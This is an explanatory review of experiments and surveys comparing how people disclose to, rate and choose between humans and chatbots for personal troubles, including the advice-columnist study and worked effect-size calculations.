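# Human or AI for Personal Troubles: What Experiments Show about Disclosure, Ratings and Choice

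## What the experiments compare and how they measure it

Researchers study what happens when people take a personal trouble, such as a quarrel or a difficult time at work, to a chatbot instead of another person. A chatbot here means a program like ChatGPT or Claude that answers in ordinary language. In a typical experiment, participants describe a problem of their own or read someone else's, then rate a reply written by a human or a chatbot. In other experiments, researchers measure how much participants reveal, or ask them beforehand whether they would prefer to hear from a human or a chatbot.

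Readers tend to score AI-written replies higher than human-written ones, but they score a reply lower if they believe an AI wrote it, and many still say they want a human. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, calls this "two dueling effects and a paradox". Some experiments also find that people tell a chatbot more than they tell a person, though researchers dispute that.

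A woman who has quarrelled with her brother over their mother's care might type the story into a chatbot, including a cruel remark she made but left out when she told a friend. She might find the chatbot's reply kinder and more useful than the friend's. But if someone asked her the next day whom she would turn to if it happened again, she might say she would rather ask a person.

Surveys show parts of this pattern. In May 2026, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University surveyed 1,000 Americans who use AI for social or emotional purposes. While 39% said they occasionally tell AI things they would not tell other people, 59% would rather talk to friends or family than to their AI, and only 11% preferred the AI. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of US adults aged 18 to 49, reports a similar split. About a third used AI more than once a week for mental health concerns,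 but the vast majority would still turn primarily to family and friends. Its respondents came from a commercial online panel, so the shares describe that panel and not the country.

### How many people use AI this way

The most solid figure for a whole population comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 from a standing panel that represents all US adults. One in ten said they use chatbots for emotional support. Since only about half of adults use chatbots, that is roughly one in five users. Among all adults under 30, whether or not they use chatbots, the share is one in five, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

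Other estimates vary widely. Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, found reports ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users and calculated a weighted average of about 27%, which they acknowledge is imprecise. Surveys define "mental health support" differently or leave it undefined, and they do not all take percentages of the same group. One source in the review reports 16% of all US adults, and another reports 49% of language-model users with a mental disorder. Verifying respondents' identity also matters: the five polls that did so averaged 19%, while the fourteen with no such check, or none that they specified, averaged 35.8%.

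The lowest figures count conversations rather than people. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, classified 2.9% of about 4.5 million Claude conversations as "affective", a category that covers emotional support, advice about other people, coaching and companionship. Someone who asks about a quarrel once a month and about spreadsheets every day would count as a "yes" in a survey but add little to the share of affective conversations, so both kinds of figure can be right.

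Most of the newer surveys land between a fifth and a third, depending on whom they count:

- Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI use it for emotional support or other help with mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress it is almost half.
- Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* covers an October 2026 poll of 2,000 British adults for the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank. It found that 21% use chatbots for personal guidance, and 54% of those found AI more helpful than family and friends.
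- The RAND Corporation put the share of Americans aged 12 to 21 who seek mental health advice from chatbots at 19.2%, up from 13.1% a year earlier, as The Washington Times (2026) reported.

A survey by the insurer AXA and the polling firm Ipsos produced a much higher figure than these. Euronews (2026) reports that it found more than six in ten people across 18 countries seeking mental health advice through AI. Broad wording also raises the count. Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026) reports that nearly half of Europeans aged 11 to 25 have at some point discussed "intimate or personal matters" with a chatbot, but discussing such matters is a much broader category than seeking support.

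### Four things to measure

Researchers who study troubles like the woman's quarrel can measure four separate things, and experiments differ in which of them they cover.

**Self-disclosure** is telling another party personal information, thoughts or feelings. Researchers measure it by asking people how much they revealed, by having observers rate transcripts, or by scoring the length and intimacy of what people said. In the earlier example, she disclosed the cruel remark to the chatbot but not to her friend.

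A **blind rating** is a judgement of a reply by someone who does not know whether a human or an AI wrote it. This separates the effect of the words from the effect of knowing who wrote them. The woman in the example never made a blind rating, since she knew which reply came from the chatbot.

A **labelled rating** is a judgement by someone whom the researchers have told, truly or falsely, who the author is. False labels sound like a nuisance but they are the useful part, because they let researchers separate the effect of the words from the effect of the name on them. Suppose readers score replies from 1 to 7, with these invented averages:

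| | Readers told "a human wrote this" | Readers told "an AI wrote this" |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written reply | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| AI-written reply | 5.6 | 5.3 |

In either column, the AI-written reply scores 0.6 higher than the human-written one. This is the content advantage, or how much higher people rate AI-written text when the label stays the same. In either row, the AI label lowers the rating by 0.3, which is the label penalty. Labels outside the laboratory are mostly true, so the everyday comparison is along the diagonal, between the AI-written reply labelled as AI (5.3) and the human-written reply labelled as human (5.0). The AI reply still scores higher, by the content advantage minus the label penalty. If the penalty were 0.8, the same AI reply would score lower than the human one. A study that reports only one of the two effects is therefore not enough to predict how people will rate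 honestly labelled replies.

**Preference or choice** concerns whom people want to hear from. A stated preference is an answer to a hypothetical question and has no consequences. A source choice is made before the reply and determines who writes it. The woman's answer the next day was a stated preference. If she had been in a hurry at midnight and only the chatbot had been available, she might have chosen the other source.

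It also matters who rates the reply. A recipient rates a reply to their own problem, while a third-party rater judges a reply to someone else's. The third-party rater can notice warmth or good sense in the reply but doesn't have the problem it might help with.

Few studies take more than one or two of these measurements. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out that participants in most earlier comparisons neither knew the source of the support nor could choose it. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, also note that most researchers had assigned people a source. Both teams ran studies in which participants chose a source and then rated what they received. But participants always knew whether the source was a human or an AI, so neither design includes a blind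 rating. The full puzzle is that a single person discloses more to an AI, rates its responses higher when the source is hidden and lower when they are labelled as AI, and then chooses a human. This picture is largely pieced together from different people doing different tasks, which alone could explain some of the apparent contradiction.

### What a rating of empathy is a rating of

Most of the rating scales are about empathy, a word psychologists use for several things. Wenger and colleagues separate three components. Perspective taking is understanding what the other person thinks and feels. Experience sharing is feeling it with them. Empathic concern, or compassion, is caring about their suffering and wanting to reduce it. A friend might see why the brother's words stung (perspective taking) without being upset herself (no experience sharing), and still bring over dinner (empathic concern).

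Wenger and colleagues hold that an AI has no emotional experience, so it cannot share a feeling and has no genuine motive to help. On this view, its expressions of empathy are imitations, and some critics call them deceptive. Other researchers reply that what matters is whether the recipient feels comforted and validated, whatever produced the words.

The experiments cannot settle this, since their questionnaires measure only what the reader perceives. In Wenger and colleagues' first study, participants rated their agreement, on a seven-point scale, with statements such as "The response was empathetic" and "Reading this response makes me feel cared for". A high score means that the text came across as empathic. Someone who believes that nobody was there to care can still give a high score, and can want a human without contradicting that score.

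### Which human the AI is up against

The humans in these experiments vary widely, but they are often anonymous strangers from an online panel. In Shi and colleagues' live conversations, the human listener was another participant, who was told to be supportive and had five minutes of text chat. In Wenger and colleagues' first study, five undergraduate research assistants wrote all the human replies, each responding to 20 imagined misfortunes. Their third study used a higher standard for the human replies, with some by online workers that raters had picked out as highly empathic and others by trained crisis responders.

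Other experiments use newspaper advice columnists, who write polished prose partly for other readers, or therapists and physicians, who are trained but may be answering a single written message from someone they have never met, which is very different from therapy. Friends are the hardest to bring into an experiment, though they are whom most people have in mind when they say they would rather talk to a human. A friend knows the people involved, remembers the last quarrel and will ask about it next week. An experiment in which an AI reply does better than a stranger's paragraph therefore doesn't show that AI does better than a friend.

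In Shi and colleagues' first three studies, where the human was another participant, between 63% and 76% chose to share an emotional experience with the AI. In their fourth study, the question did not specify who the human would be, and more participants preferred a human. Shi and colleagues suggest that people may have pictured someone close to them, or a therapist.

The term "social dilemma" has two meanings in the research literature. In the advice experiments, it means an everyday problem between people, such as whether to confront a flatmate about money. Economists and game theorists use it for a game in which each player's self-interest conflicts with the group's, as when every fisherman gains by taking more fish but all of them lose when the stock collapses. A search for the phrase returns studies of both kinds.

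### Reading the numbers

In a within-person design, each participant judges both the human and the AI, and researchers compare that person's two judgments. In a between-person design, each participant meets only one of them, ideally assigned at random, and researchers compare the groups. Within-person designs need fewer people because someone who tends to rate generously does so for both, so the tendency cancels out. But seeing both also encourages participants to compare them directly, which they may never do in daily life.

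Shi and colleagues made a within-person comparison by having 1,894 participants rate, before any conversation, what they expected from a human listener and from an AI. In two of the studies, they then made a between-person comparison by randomly assigning people to talk to one or the other.

Cohen's *d* makes results comparable across studies that use different scales. For two groups, it is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical distance of individual scores from their average. If AI replies average 5.5, human replies average 5.0 and the standard deviation is 1, then *d* = 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier studies) cited by Shi and colleagues found an AI advantage of 0.55 in short empathic replies. If scores follow a bell curve, this means a randomly picked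 AI reply outscores a randomly picked human one about 65% of the time.

For within-person data, researchers often divide by the standard deviation of the individual gaps instead. On average, participants in Shi and colleagues' study expected 0.79 points more emotional support from a human. The gaps had a standard deviation of about 1.84, so *d* = 0.79 / 1.84 = 0.43. Participants also expected the human to be more judgemental (*d* = 0.71). These values are not directly comparable with between-person ones. If nearly everybody shows the same half-point gap, the gaps vary so little that the paired *d* can be huge, even though the average difference is still half a point.

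The usual measure for choices is the odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. After the conversations, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, against 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The odds are 70.1 / 29.9 = 2.34 and 45.5 / 54.5 = 0.83, so the odds ratio is about 2.8. This is easy to misread as the ratio of the two percentages, which is only about 1.5.

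### Two older ideas about people and machines

Studies throughout this literature draw on two lines of research that predate today's chatbots and lead to opposite expectations. One is the view that people treat computers as social actors. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford found that people apply social habits to machines without believing that the machines are persons. For instance, people rated a computer's performance more kindly when that same computer asked for the rating. On this view, people should confide in a chatbot and respond to its sympathy much as they would with a human.

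The other is algorithm aversion, the reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does as well as a human or better. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes turned to a human forecaster who made bigger ones. That fits the label penalty and the preference for a human, but the analogy is imperfect. A forecast can be checked against the outcome, so we can say that the people who dropped the algorithm chose badly. There is no comparable check for a reply about a quarrel with a brother. A "better" reply is mostly one that readers rated higher, so a woman who prefers her friend's clumsier answer has not obviously made a mistake.

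## How much people tell a chatbot and how much they tell a person

Survey researchers have known for decades that people admit more on a form than to an interviewer. *It's Only a Computer*, a 2014 conference paper by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, traces the finding to early computer questionnaires. In 1973, John Greist and colleagues used a computer to ask people about suicidal thoughts and got more honest answers than traditional assessments did. In 1996, Suzanne Weisband and Sara Kiesler pooled the studies of computer forms and found that people disclosed more on them, especially about anything illegal, unethical or stigmatised. They suggested that people feel as if their answers "disappear" into the machine.

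People also reported more abortions, more alcohol and drug use, and more sexual partners on paper forms they filled in alone than they did to an interviewer, so the computer itself was not essential. Researchers generally take the higher figures to reflect more honest answers, since few people have a reason to report an abortion they did not have.

When a form replaces an interviewer, no interviewer is present and nobody sees the answers as the person gives them. Each of these changes seems to make people more open on its own. In one experiment, people who talked by computer from separate rooms disclosed more than people who talked face to face, even though someone was still reading every word. In another, an interviewer asked the questions in person, but respondents wrote down their answers and sealed them in an envelope, and they also answered more honestly.

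But people also disclose more to someone they have rapport with, and a form can't build rapport by nodding or asking what happened next. Gratch and colleagues wanted to know whether a machine could provide some of that rapport while keeping the privacy of a form.

### The virtual interviewer

In one study, 239 adults recruited through Craigslist had a spoken interview with an animated character on a screen. The interview began with easy questions, such as where the participant was from, moved on to symptoms such as poor sleep, and ended with pleasant topics, such as what the participant was most proud of. The character nodded, asked follow-up questions and said things like "I'm sorry to hear that".

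In some sessions, software ran the character. In others, people in another room decided when it should speak, nod or ask a follow-up question, a set-up called Wizard of Oz. The researchers randomly assigned participants to hear one of two explanations, regardless of how the character was actually controlled. They told one group that it used artificial intelligence and chose its replies with equations. They told the other that it was "like a puppet", and that a colleague next door would see and hear them and pick from pre-recorded lines. Some people therefore thought they were alone with a computer when a person was listening, while others thought they had a human listener but were talking only to software.

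Afterwards, participants filled in a questionnaire about how afraid they had been of the interviewer's judgement. Those who believed the character was automatic averaged 16.5, against 18.6 for those who believed a person controlled it. They also scored lower on impression management, the effort to look good to others (56.3 against 59.8). Whether a person or software actually ran the character made no detectable difference to either score. It affected only how usable people found the system, which they rated higher when a person ran it, probably because the software made more mistakes.

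These differences are modest. The paper reports *d* = 0.75 for fear of judgement, which would be a nearly large effect, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to about 0.39. The difference in impression management only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than one time in twenty.

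The researchers also excluded many participants, leaving 145 of the original 239. They dropped 21 sessions in which the operator had found out what the participant believed, nine in which the software failed, and everyone who gave the wrong answer when asked who had controlled the character. Excluding people for what they came to believe can unbalance groups that started out comparable. For example, someone in the "computer" group who felt uneasy during the interview might have concluded that a person was watching and been excluded for that reason.

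Fear of judgement is not the same as disclosure, and Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that they had only participants' own reports. Lucas and colleagues added measures of behaviour in a journal paper later in 2014. According to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Dr. Gale Lucas's Human-AI Interaction Research Featured in Fast Company* (2025), human observers judged that people who believed the interviewer was automatic were willing to share more openly. Software that reads facial expressions also detected more willingness to show sadness. These results are harder to attribute to how people fill in questionnaires.

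Both groups in this experiment spoke to the same character. In the "human" group, a stranger next door could watch the participants but could answer only with recorded lines, which is unusually poor human company. One participant complained, "I don't even know these people." Nobody talked to a friend, a therapist or even a visible stranger, yet people often cite the experiment as evidence that we confide more in machines than in each other. In an equivalent experiment, the woman who quarrelled with her brother would type her story into a chatbot with or without a stranger reading along. We would learn little about whether she would say more to the chatbot than to her friend.

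The experiment tests how removing a human watcher changes what people disclose. In USC Today, Lucas described the effect similarly, as a difference between what a person will admit "in person versus anonymously".

### When the amount comes out equal

In 2018, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner tested whether confiding does people as much good when they think the listener is a chatbot. As Ho describes in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, 98 people chatted online with a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a person. They were randomly assigned to discuss either their feelings about a concern or only facts. *Replika in the Metaverse*, a paper on companion chatbots, quotes the study's finding that people who confided in the supposed chatbot "experienced as many emotional, relational and psychological benefits" as those who confided in a supposed person. Participants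 benefited more from talking about feelings than from talking about facts.

This finding concerns what people got out of disclosing, not how much they told, though it is sometimes cited as showing that people disclose equally to chatbots and humans. In her dissertation, Ho (2018) reports that disclosure behaviour and later well-being did depend on who people thought the partner was. The experiment also had only 98 people in four groups, about 25 in each, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

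In *Digital Confessions* (2024), Croes and colleagues had 286 people talk to either a human or a chatbot, which was either high or low in empathy, and then report how intimate their disclosures had been. The two groups reported equal intimacy, but people feared judgement less from the chatbot and trusted the human more.

Only feeling anonymous directly predicted how intimate people's disclosures were. Fear of judgment and trust did not, so the data don't quite support the explanation that lower fear opened people up to the chatbot while lower trust held them back, cancelling each other out. A chatbot can apparently make people less afraid of being judged without getting them to say anything more intimate. However, the researchers asked participants how anonymous they felt and did not vary anonymity, so people who had already said something intimate may have come to feel more anonymous afterwards.

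### When people tell a human more

*Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech* (Laban, George and colleagues, 2020) reports the clearest results in favour of a human. In three laboratory experiments with 26, 27 and 61 people, every participant talked to a human, a small humanoid robot called NAO and a Google Nest Mini voice assistant, in random order. The human was a researcher who asked scripted questions and kept quiet during the answers so that he wouldn't be a better conversationalist than the machines. He also operated both devices from another room, though participants believed the devices worked by themselves.

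The researchers transcribed the recordings and counted the words in each answer:

| Average words per answer | Human | Robot | Voice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (26 people) | 132 | 97 | 90 |
| Experiment 2 (27 people) | 89 | 46 | 47 |
| Experiment 3 (61 people) | 127 | 86 | 85 |

The differences in the first experiment could be due to chance, but the differences between the human and each device are clear in the second and third. In the third, people said about 50% more words to the human than to the robot. Participants mostly agreed that they had disclosed more to the human, although in the second experiment their ratings for the human and the robot were too close to distinguish.

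The researchers told these participants that nobody would actively listen while they talked to the devices. Such privacy seemed to help in the virtual-interviewer study, but here people still said less to the devices than to the human. One reason may be that the questions were about work, hobbies, relationships and health, and few demanded an embarrassing answer. Most participants had also never talked with a robot before, and people may keep their answers short with a machine that they doubt can understand them. The share of emotional language in the answers hardly differed between the three listeners.

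A human in the room has a face and a voice, which might account for the whole difference. Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025) removed both by using only text in *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*. Participants chatted with two copies of the same chatbot, one introduced as a chatbot and the other as a human. Dolan (2025) gives the details in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*. The first copy was called "Chatbot D12" and the second was "Sam", a research assistant. Both followed the same script, with questions on subjects such as work, health, social life and personal goals. The 22 participants wrote more to Sam, felt that they had disclosed more, and found Sam more comforting. But they rated D12 as slightly friendlier and expressed stronger positive and negative emotion in their answers to it.

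Most of the participants suspected that Sam was a chatbot too. Laban, whom Dolan interviewed, concludes that the introduction alone can trigger social habits, even in people who don't believe it. That would fit the view of computers as social actors. Participants who met two nearly identical partners may also have guessed the experiment's purpose and given the "human" longer answers to please the researchers. The result is weak evidence because the experiment had only 22 participants and the conversations were short.

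This experiment and the virtual-interviewer study had opposite results, even though in both the researchers changed only what they told people about the partner. The supposed human's role may explain the difference. In 2014, the human was a hidden observer during questions about psychological symptoms, which gave people a reason to hold back. In 2025, the questions were mild and the human was the conversation partner, which gave people a reason to make an effort.

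Doctors have the further advantage that they can act on what they hear. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation about feeling cut off from friends and family. It ended with the same question for everyone, "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" One group imagined hearing it from a doctor in person, another saw it in a chat with "Dr. Johnny Doe", and another in a chat with an AI called "MindGuideBot". On a seven-point scale, willingness to disclose averaged 4.78 for the doctor in person, 4.23 for the doctor by chat and 3.85 for the chatbot.

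Alsaad and colleagues conclude that people are less willing to disclose to chatbots than to humans, but their results support this only for a doctor seen in person (*d* = 0.59). The difference between the chatbot and the doctor by chat was small (*d* = 0.22) and could be due to chance. Willingness to disclose fell from 4.78 for the doctor in person to 3.85 for the chatbot, and moving the doctor to chat accounted for more than half of that drop. Participants also may not have noticed whether they were chatting with a doctor or a chatbot. Those who saw the doctor's chat agreed nearly as strongly that they had chatted with a machine (5.1 out of 7) as those who saw the chatbot's (5.9).

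The researchers expected people to feel less inhibited with the chatbot, but found no sign of this. Scores for feeling free of constraint were 4.44 for the chatbot, 4.52 for the doctor by chat and 4.76 for the doctor in person, too close to tell apart. The researchers suggest that people hold back from medical AI because they doubt its accountability, privacy and sincerity. However, participants only imagined the consultations and never had to talk about hearing voices, and people do not always predict accurately how embarrassment will affect them.

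### Pooled results

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled experiments that compared human partners with artificial ones, including chatbots, robots and animated characters. Nine of the studies measured self-disclosure, providing 21 comparisons. The average difference was practically zero, at 0.025 in favour of the artificial partner on a version of Cohen's *d* that corrects for small samples. The 95% confidence interval, the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.16 to 0.21, so the true average difference is probably small at most, in either direction.

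An average near zero can mean that there were too few studies to detect a difference, so Zhou and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were about eleven times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one, which is some evidence that people disclose equally to artificial partners and humans. The same review found that people rated artificial partners as less likeable and less competent than humans, so people seem able to disclose as much to a listener they like less.

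Nine studies are too few to show much about particular situations. If people disclose more to a machine about shameful things and less about ordinary ones, the two effects could cancel out in the average. The results varied between studies no more than chance might produce, so Zhou and colleagues did not test what made disclosure rise or fall. *Self-Disclosure and AI Conversational Agents in Healthcare Contexts* (2025) pools 21 studies to look for such factors, but it covers only conversations with AI and does not compare AI with human listeners.

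The review also covers an earlier generation of machines. Its searches ended in February 2024, and no study using generative AI met its criteria. One criterion was that the human and artificial partners had to behave alike. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of believing that a partner is a machine, but it excludes any effect of a chatbot behaving differently from a person, for instance by asking better questions or sharing more.

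*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) compared replies written in advance by humans with replies written in advance by a language model. Across two studies, 492 people received one or the other during a text version of the Fast Friends Procedure, a method for building a relationship quickly. The AI-written replies disclosed more emotions and personal experiences, all presumably invented, than the human ones. The Debrief's *AI outperformed humans at emotional connections* quotes the paper's finding that participants "disclosed more information themselves in interactions with AI", and reports that they tended to disclose more when the replies did.

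People often answer a confidence with one of their own, so the replies may have drawn participants out. The link between the model's openness and the participants' is a correlation, since Kleinert and colleagues did not instruct the model to be more or less open while keeping everything else the same. But it suggests that an AI can get people to say more through what it writes, apart from any relief they feel at not having a human there.

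The main comparisons line up as follows:

| Study | What people compared or met | Measure | Where disclosure was higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratch and colleagues, with the later journal paper | The same animated interviewer, described as automatic or as controlled by a person | Fear of judgement, impression management, displayed sadness, observers' ratings | Automatic interviewer |
| Ho, Hancock and Miner | A chat partner described as a chatbot or a person | Benefits after disclosing | Equal benefits; amount told is a separate question |
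| Laban and colleagues | A human, a robot and a voice assistant | Words spoken and self-report | Human |
| *Digital Confessions* | A human or a chatbot | Self-reported intimacy | No difference |
| Warren-Smith and colleagues | The same chatbot, introduced as a human or a chatbot | Words written and self-report | Supposed human |
| Alsaad and colleagues | An imagined doctor in person, doctor by chat or chatbot | Stated willingness to disclose | Doctor in person |
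| Kleinert and colleagues | Replies written by a human or an AI | Participants' own disclosure | AI-written replies |

### When people tell a machine more

Some of the disagreement comes from how studies measure disclosure. Suppose the woman tells her friend about the quarrel in 600 words and leaves out the cruel remark, then tells a chatbot in 150 words and includes it. By word count, she disclosed more to her friend, though she told her secret only to the chatbot. Her answers to a questionnaire about intimacy might reflect this, but only if she has the secret in mind.

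The old studies of forms could measure whether people revealed secrets because they asked everyone about the same specific facts, such as drug use, and compared how many people in each group admitted to them. Few experiments with chatbots have done this. People who truthfully say they tell AI things they tell nobody else, as many did in the Elon University survey, may also still talk far more to their friends.

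When people tell a machine more than they tell a person, they are usually ashamed of something and afraid of someone's judgement. *Disclosure is not destigmatization*, a 2026 article on AI and mental health stigma, cites a later study by Lucas and colleagues in which service members reported more symptoms to a virtual interviewer than in the standard post-deployment assessment. They may well have worried about who would read the official assessment. The article also says that people find AI attractive to confide in when they feel ashamed or embarrassed, or expect to be judged. It warns that someone can become more open with an AI and still hide the same trouble from everyone else.

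People who are anxious around others may also gain more than most from talking to a machine. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* (Laban, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people with high social anxiety felt less anxious and less tense when they knew they would be talking to a robot instead of a human. Feeling less tense doesn't guarantee that people say more, as *Digital Confessions* shows, but it might lead anxious people to start a conversation they would otherwise avoid. In *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care*, about a quarter of the 500 people surveyed were not comfortable sharing mental health information with a mental health professional. A chatbot may have most to offer this group, though only 47.4% of the whole sample were comfortable sharing such information with one.

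Many people feel about as comfortable with an AI interviewer as with a human one. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) used an AI to conduct phone interviews that included questions about personal finances, crime and violence. Most respondents who took part in the follow-up said they were at least as comfortable with the AI as with a human interviewer. That group includes everyone who felt no difference, so the result doesn't show that most preferred the AI. Nobody in the first round of interviews said they were more comfortable with the AI, and six people in the second round did.

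People can also put less effort into their answers when no human is listening. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), a study of AI-led interviews, five of 15 participants felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be observing or evaluating them. Others gave shallower answers because they felt no obligation to keep a human listener engaged. These reactions would push a measure of disclosure in opposite directions. When the questions are about ordinary life and people have little to hide, the loss of effort may well be the larger effect. That would fit the short answers that Laban and colleagues' participants gave to their robot.

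Whether the listener is a human or a machine seems to affect what people talk about less than how much they say. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) cites research in which the spread of topics was similar for a human, a humanoid robot and a voice-only agent. However, *Personally speaking*, a paper on how to classify self-disclosure, cites evidence that chatbots may draw out more negative disclosures than human listeners. The woman might talk about her brother to either listener but dwell more on her resentment with the chatbot.

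Experiments disagree on whether people disclose more to a chatbot with a face. A face could encourage disclosure by making the chatbot seem more like a companion, or discourage it by making the chatbot seem more like somebody watching. In *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* (Schlögl, 2023), people disclosed more broadly and deeply to a chatbot with a human appearance than to one with a robot's picture or a plain circle. But a counselling experiment reviewed in *From robots to chatbots* found that people disclosed less when the chatbot had a visual cue, especially if it also had an introverted personality.

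Almost all of these comparisons come from a single conversation, often with a kind of machine that participants had never used. With repeated use, the novelty may wear off, and people may feel more or less watched. Gratch and colleagues mention a study in which patients' efforts to look good increased over repeated conversations with an animated character but decreased with a text-based system.

Laban, Morrison and colleagues ran a longer study, in which informal caregivers, who look after a relative or friend without pay, talked online with a robot called Pepper ten times over five weeks. They discussed everyday topics, and as the weeks went on the caregivers told the robot more and found it more comforting. But the study had no comparison group that talked to a human instead, and people usually open up to each other as they become acquainted. By the fifth week, the caregivers might have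 told a patient stranger just as much, or much more.

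## Advice on social and relationship dilemmas from ChatGPT, columnists and other people

People who confide a trouble often want advice on what to do. Newspaper advice columns supply researchers with real dilemmas and published human answers. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) used fifty of these dilemmas to compare columnists with ChatGPT, and produced the first clear case of the split between ratings and preferences. Most readers judged ChatGPT's reply better when they did not know who had written it, yet most also wanted a human to answer any dilemma of their own.

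### Fifty letters to advice columnists

Howe and colleagues randomly selected five questions from each of ten well-known advice columns, including Dear Abby, Miss Manners and The Ethicist. They chose columnists because they wanted to compare ChatGPT with people who were trying to be sympathetic. ChatGPT had seemed more empathetic than physicians in earlier comparisons, but the physicians had written only about 50 words each and were mostly passing on medical information.

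On 14 June 2023, the researchers put each question to GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT at the time. They asked it to respond, without asking for empathy, and kept its first answer. They then cut phrases that revealed the author, such as "I am a chatbot", and showed the replies to 402 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person read one question with both replies and picked which reply was more balanced, more complete, more empathetic, more helpful and better.

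ChatGPT won all five comparisons. The researchers put its share at about three-quarters in The Conversation's *Move over agony aunt*, while The Decoder's *ChatGPT gives better advice* reports about 70% to 85%.

Participants then learned that a computer had written one of the two replies, and tried to say which. Only 54% got it right, close enough to half that they may all have been guessing. Finally, they imagined having a social dilemma of their own that they would have to describe in writing, and chose whether a human or a computer would write the reply. 77% chose the human. Wanting to talk to someone aloud can't explain this preference, since the human would also have replied only in writing.

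In one letter, a marine biologist who studied dolphins in Southern California said she had fallen in love with a man who was moving to the Rocky Mountains for his career. She thought a long-distance relationship would be irrational. GPT-4 acknowledged how hard this was, suggested looking for a place that suited them both, such as a coastal town near mountains, and added that they might have to put their careers first. The columnist told her to "pull yourself together and give it a whirl" and said the dolphins would agree.

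Readers might understandably find GPT-4's reply more balanced and empathetic, but it does little to resolve her dilemma. The columnist specifically suggests trying the long-distance relationship for six months. A scolding that entertains a column's other readers may also lower the columnist's empathy ratings in a survey.

### The same survey with shorter replies

ChatGPT's replies were also about twice as long as the columnists', averaging 281 words against 142. A longer reply can seem more thorough, and perhaps more caring, simply because it looks as if it took more effort. Howe and colleagues therefore repeated the survey with 400 participants, this time telling GPT-4 to use fewer words than the columnist had. The average lengths were then almost equal, at 143 and 142 words.

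ChatGPT won all five comparisons again, so length cannot explain its whole advantage. Other features of style, such as an even tone or tidy structure, still could. Participants still could not pick out ChatGPT's reply (49% got it right), and 85% wanted a human to answer their own question.

The paper shows ChatGPT's exact shares only in a chart, but the test statistics for the second survey are enough to recover them. If a share *p* of *n* people choose ChatGPT, the statistic for a test against an even split is

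t = (p − 0.5) / √(p(1 − p) / (n − 1)).

A t of 10.2 with n = 400 implies that 73% of people judged ChatGPT's reply better. The same calculation gives 77% for "more complete", 75% for "more balanced", 74% for "more helpful" and 69% for "more empathetic". The method seems sound because it also gives 85% for the share who wanted a human, which matches the figure the paper states in words. ChatGPT's lead was smallest on empathy, the quality that most interested Howe and colleagues.

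The preference for a human rose by eight percentage points between the surveys, more than chance would usually produce. The design doesn't obviously explain the rise, since participants in both surveys answered the same question without knowing which reply was ChatGPT's. This unexplained rise is a reason not to treat either percentage as exact.

### How many people held both views

In these surveys, unlike in most of the research, the same people rated the replies and said whom they would want advice from. Howe and colleagues do not report how many people gave both seemingly conflicting answers, but a minimum can be calculated.

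Imagine 100 typical participants from the first survey. About 75 judged ChatGPT's reply to be better and 25 preferred the columnist's. Of the same 100, 77 wanted a human for their own question. Even if all 25 who preferred the columnist's reply were among those 77, that leaves 52 who preferred ChatGPT's reply and still wanted a human. In general, the overlap between two shares of one group is at least their sum minus 100%:

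| | Judged ChatGPT's reply better | Wanted a human for their own question | Did both, at least | Did both, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | about 75% | 77% | 52% | 75% |
| Second survey | 73% | 85% | 57% | 73% |

The minimum for the second survey uses the unrounded shares, 72.7% and 84.5%. If people's ratings were unrelated to whom they wanted advice from, the overlap would be about 58% in the first survey and 61% in the second. In both surveys, most participants judged ChatGPT's reply better but wanted a human's advice on their own dilemma. In the second survey, at least 79% of those who judged ChatGPT's reply better would still have taken their own dilemma to a human.

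Participants could prefer ChatGPT's reply and still say they wanted a human adviser, because nobody had told them which reply was ChatGPT's and so they could not learn from having liked it. Someone who preferred ChatGPT's reply but guessed that the columnist had written it would have had one more reason to want a human. Guesses were no better than chance, so if they were also unrelated to which reply people liked, about half of those who preferred ChatGPT's reply thought a human had written it.

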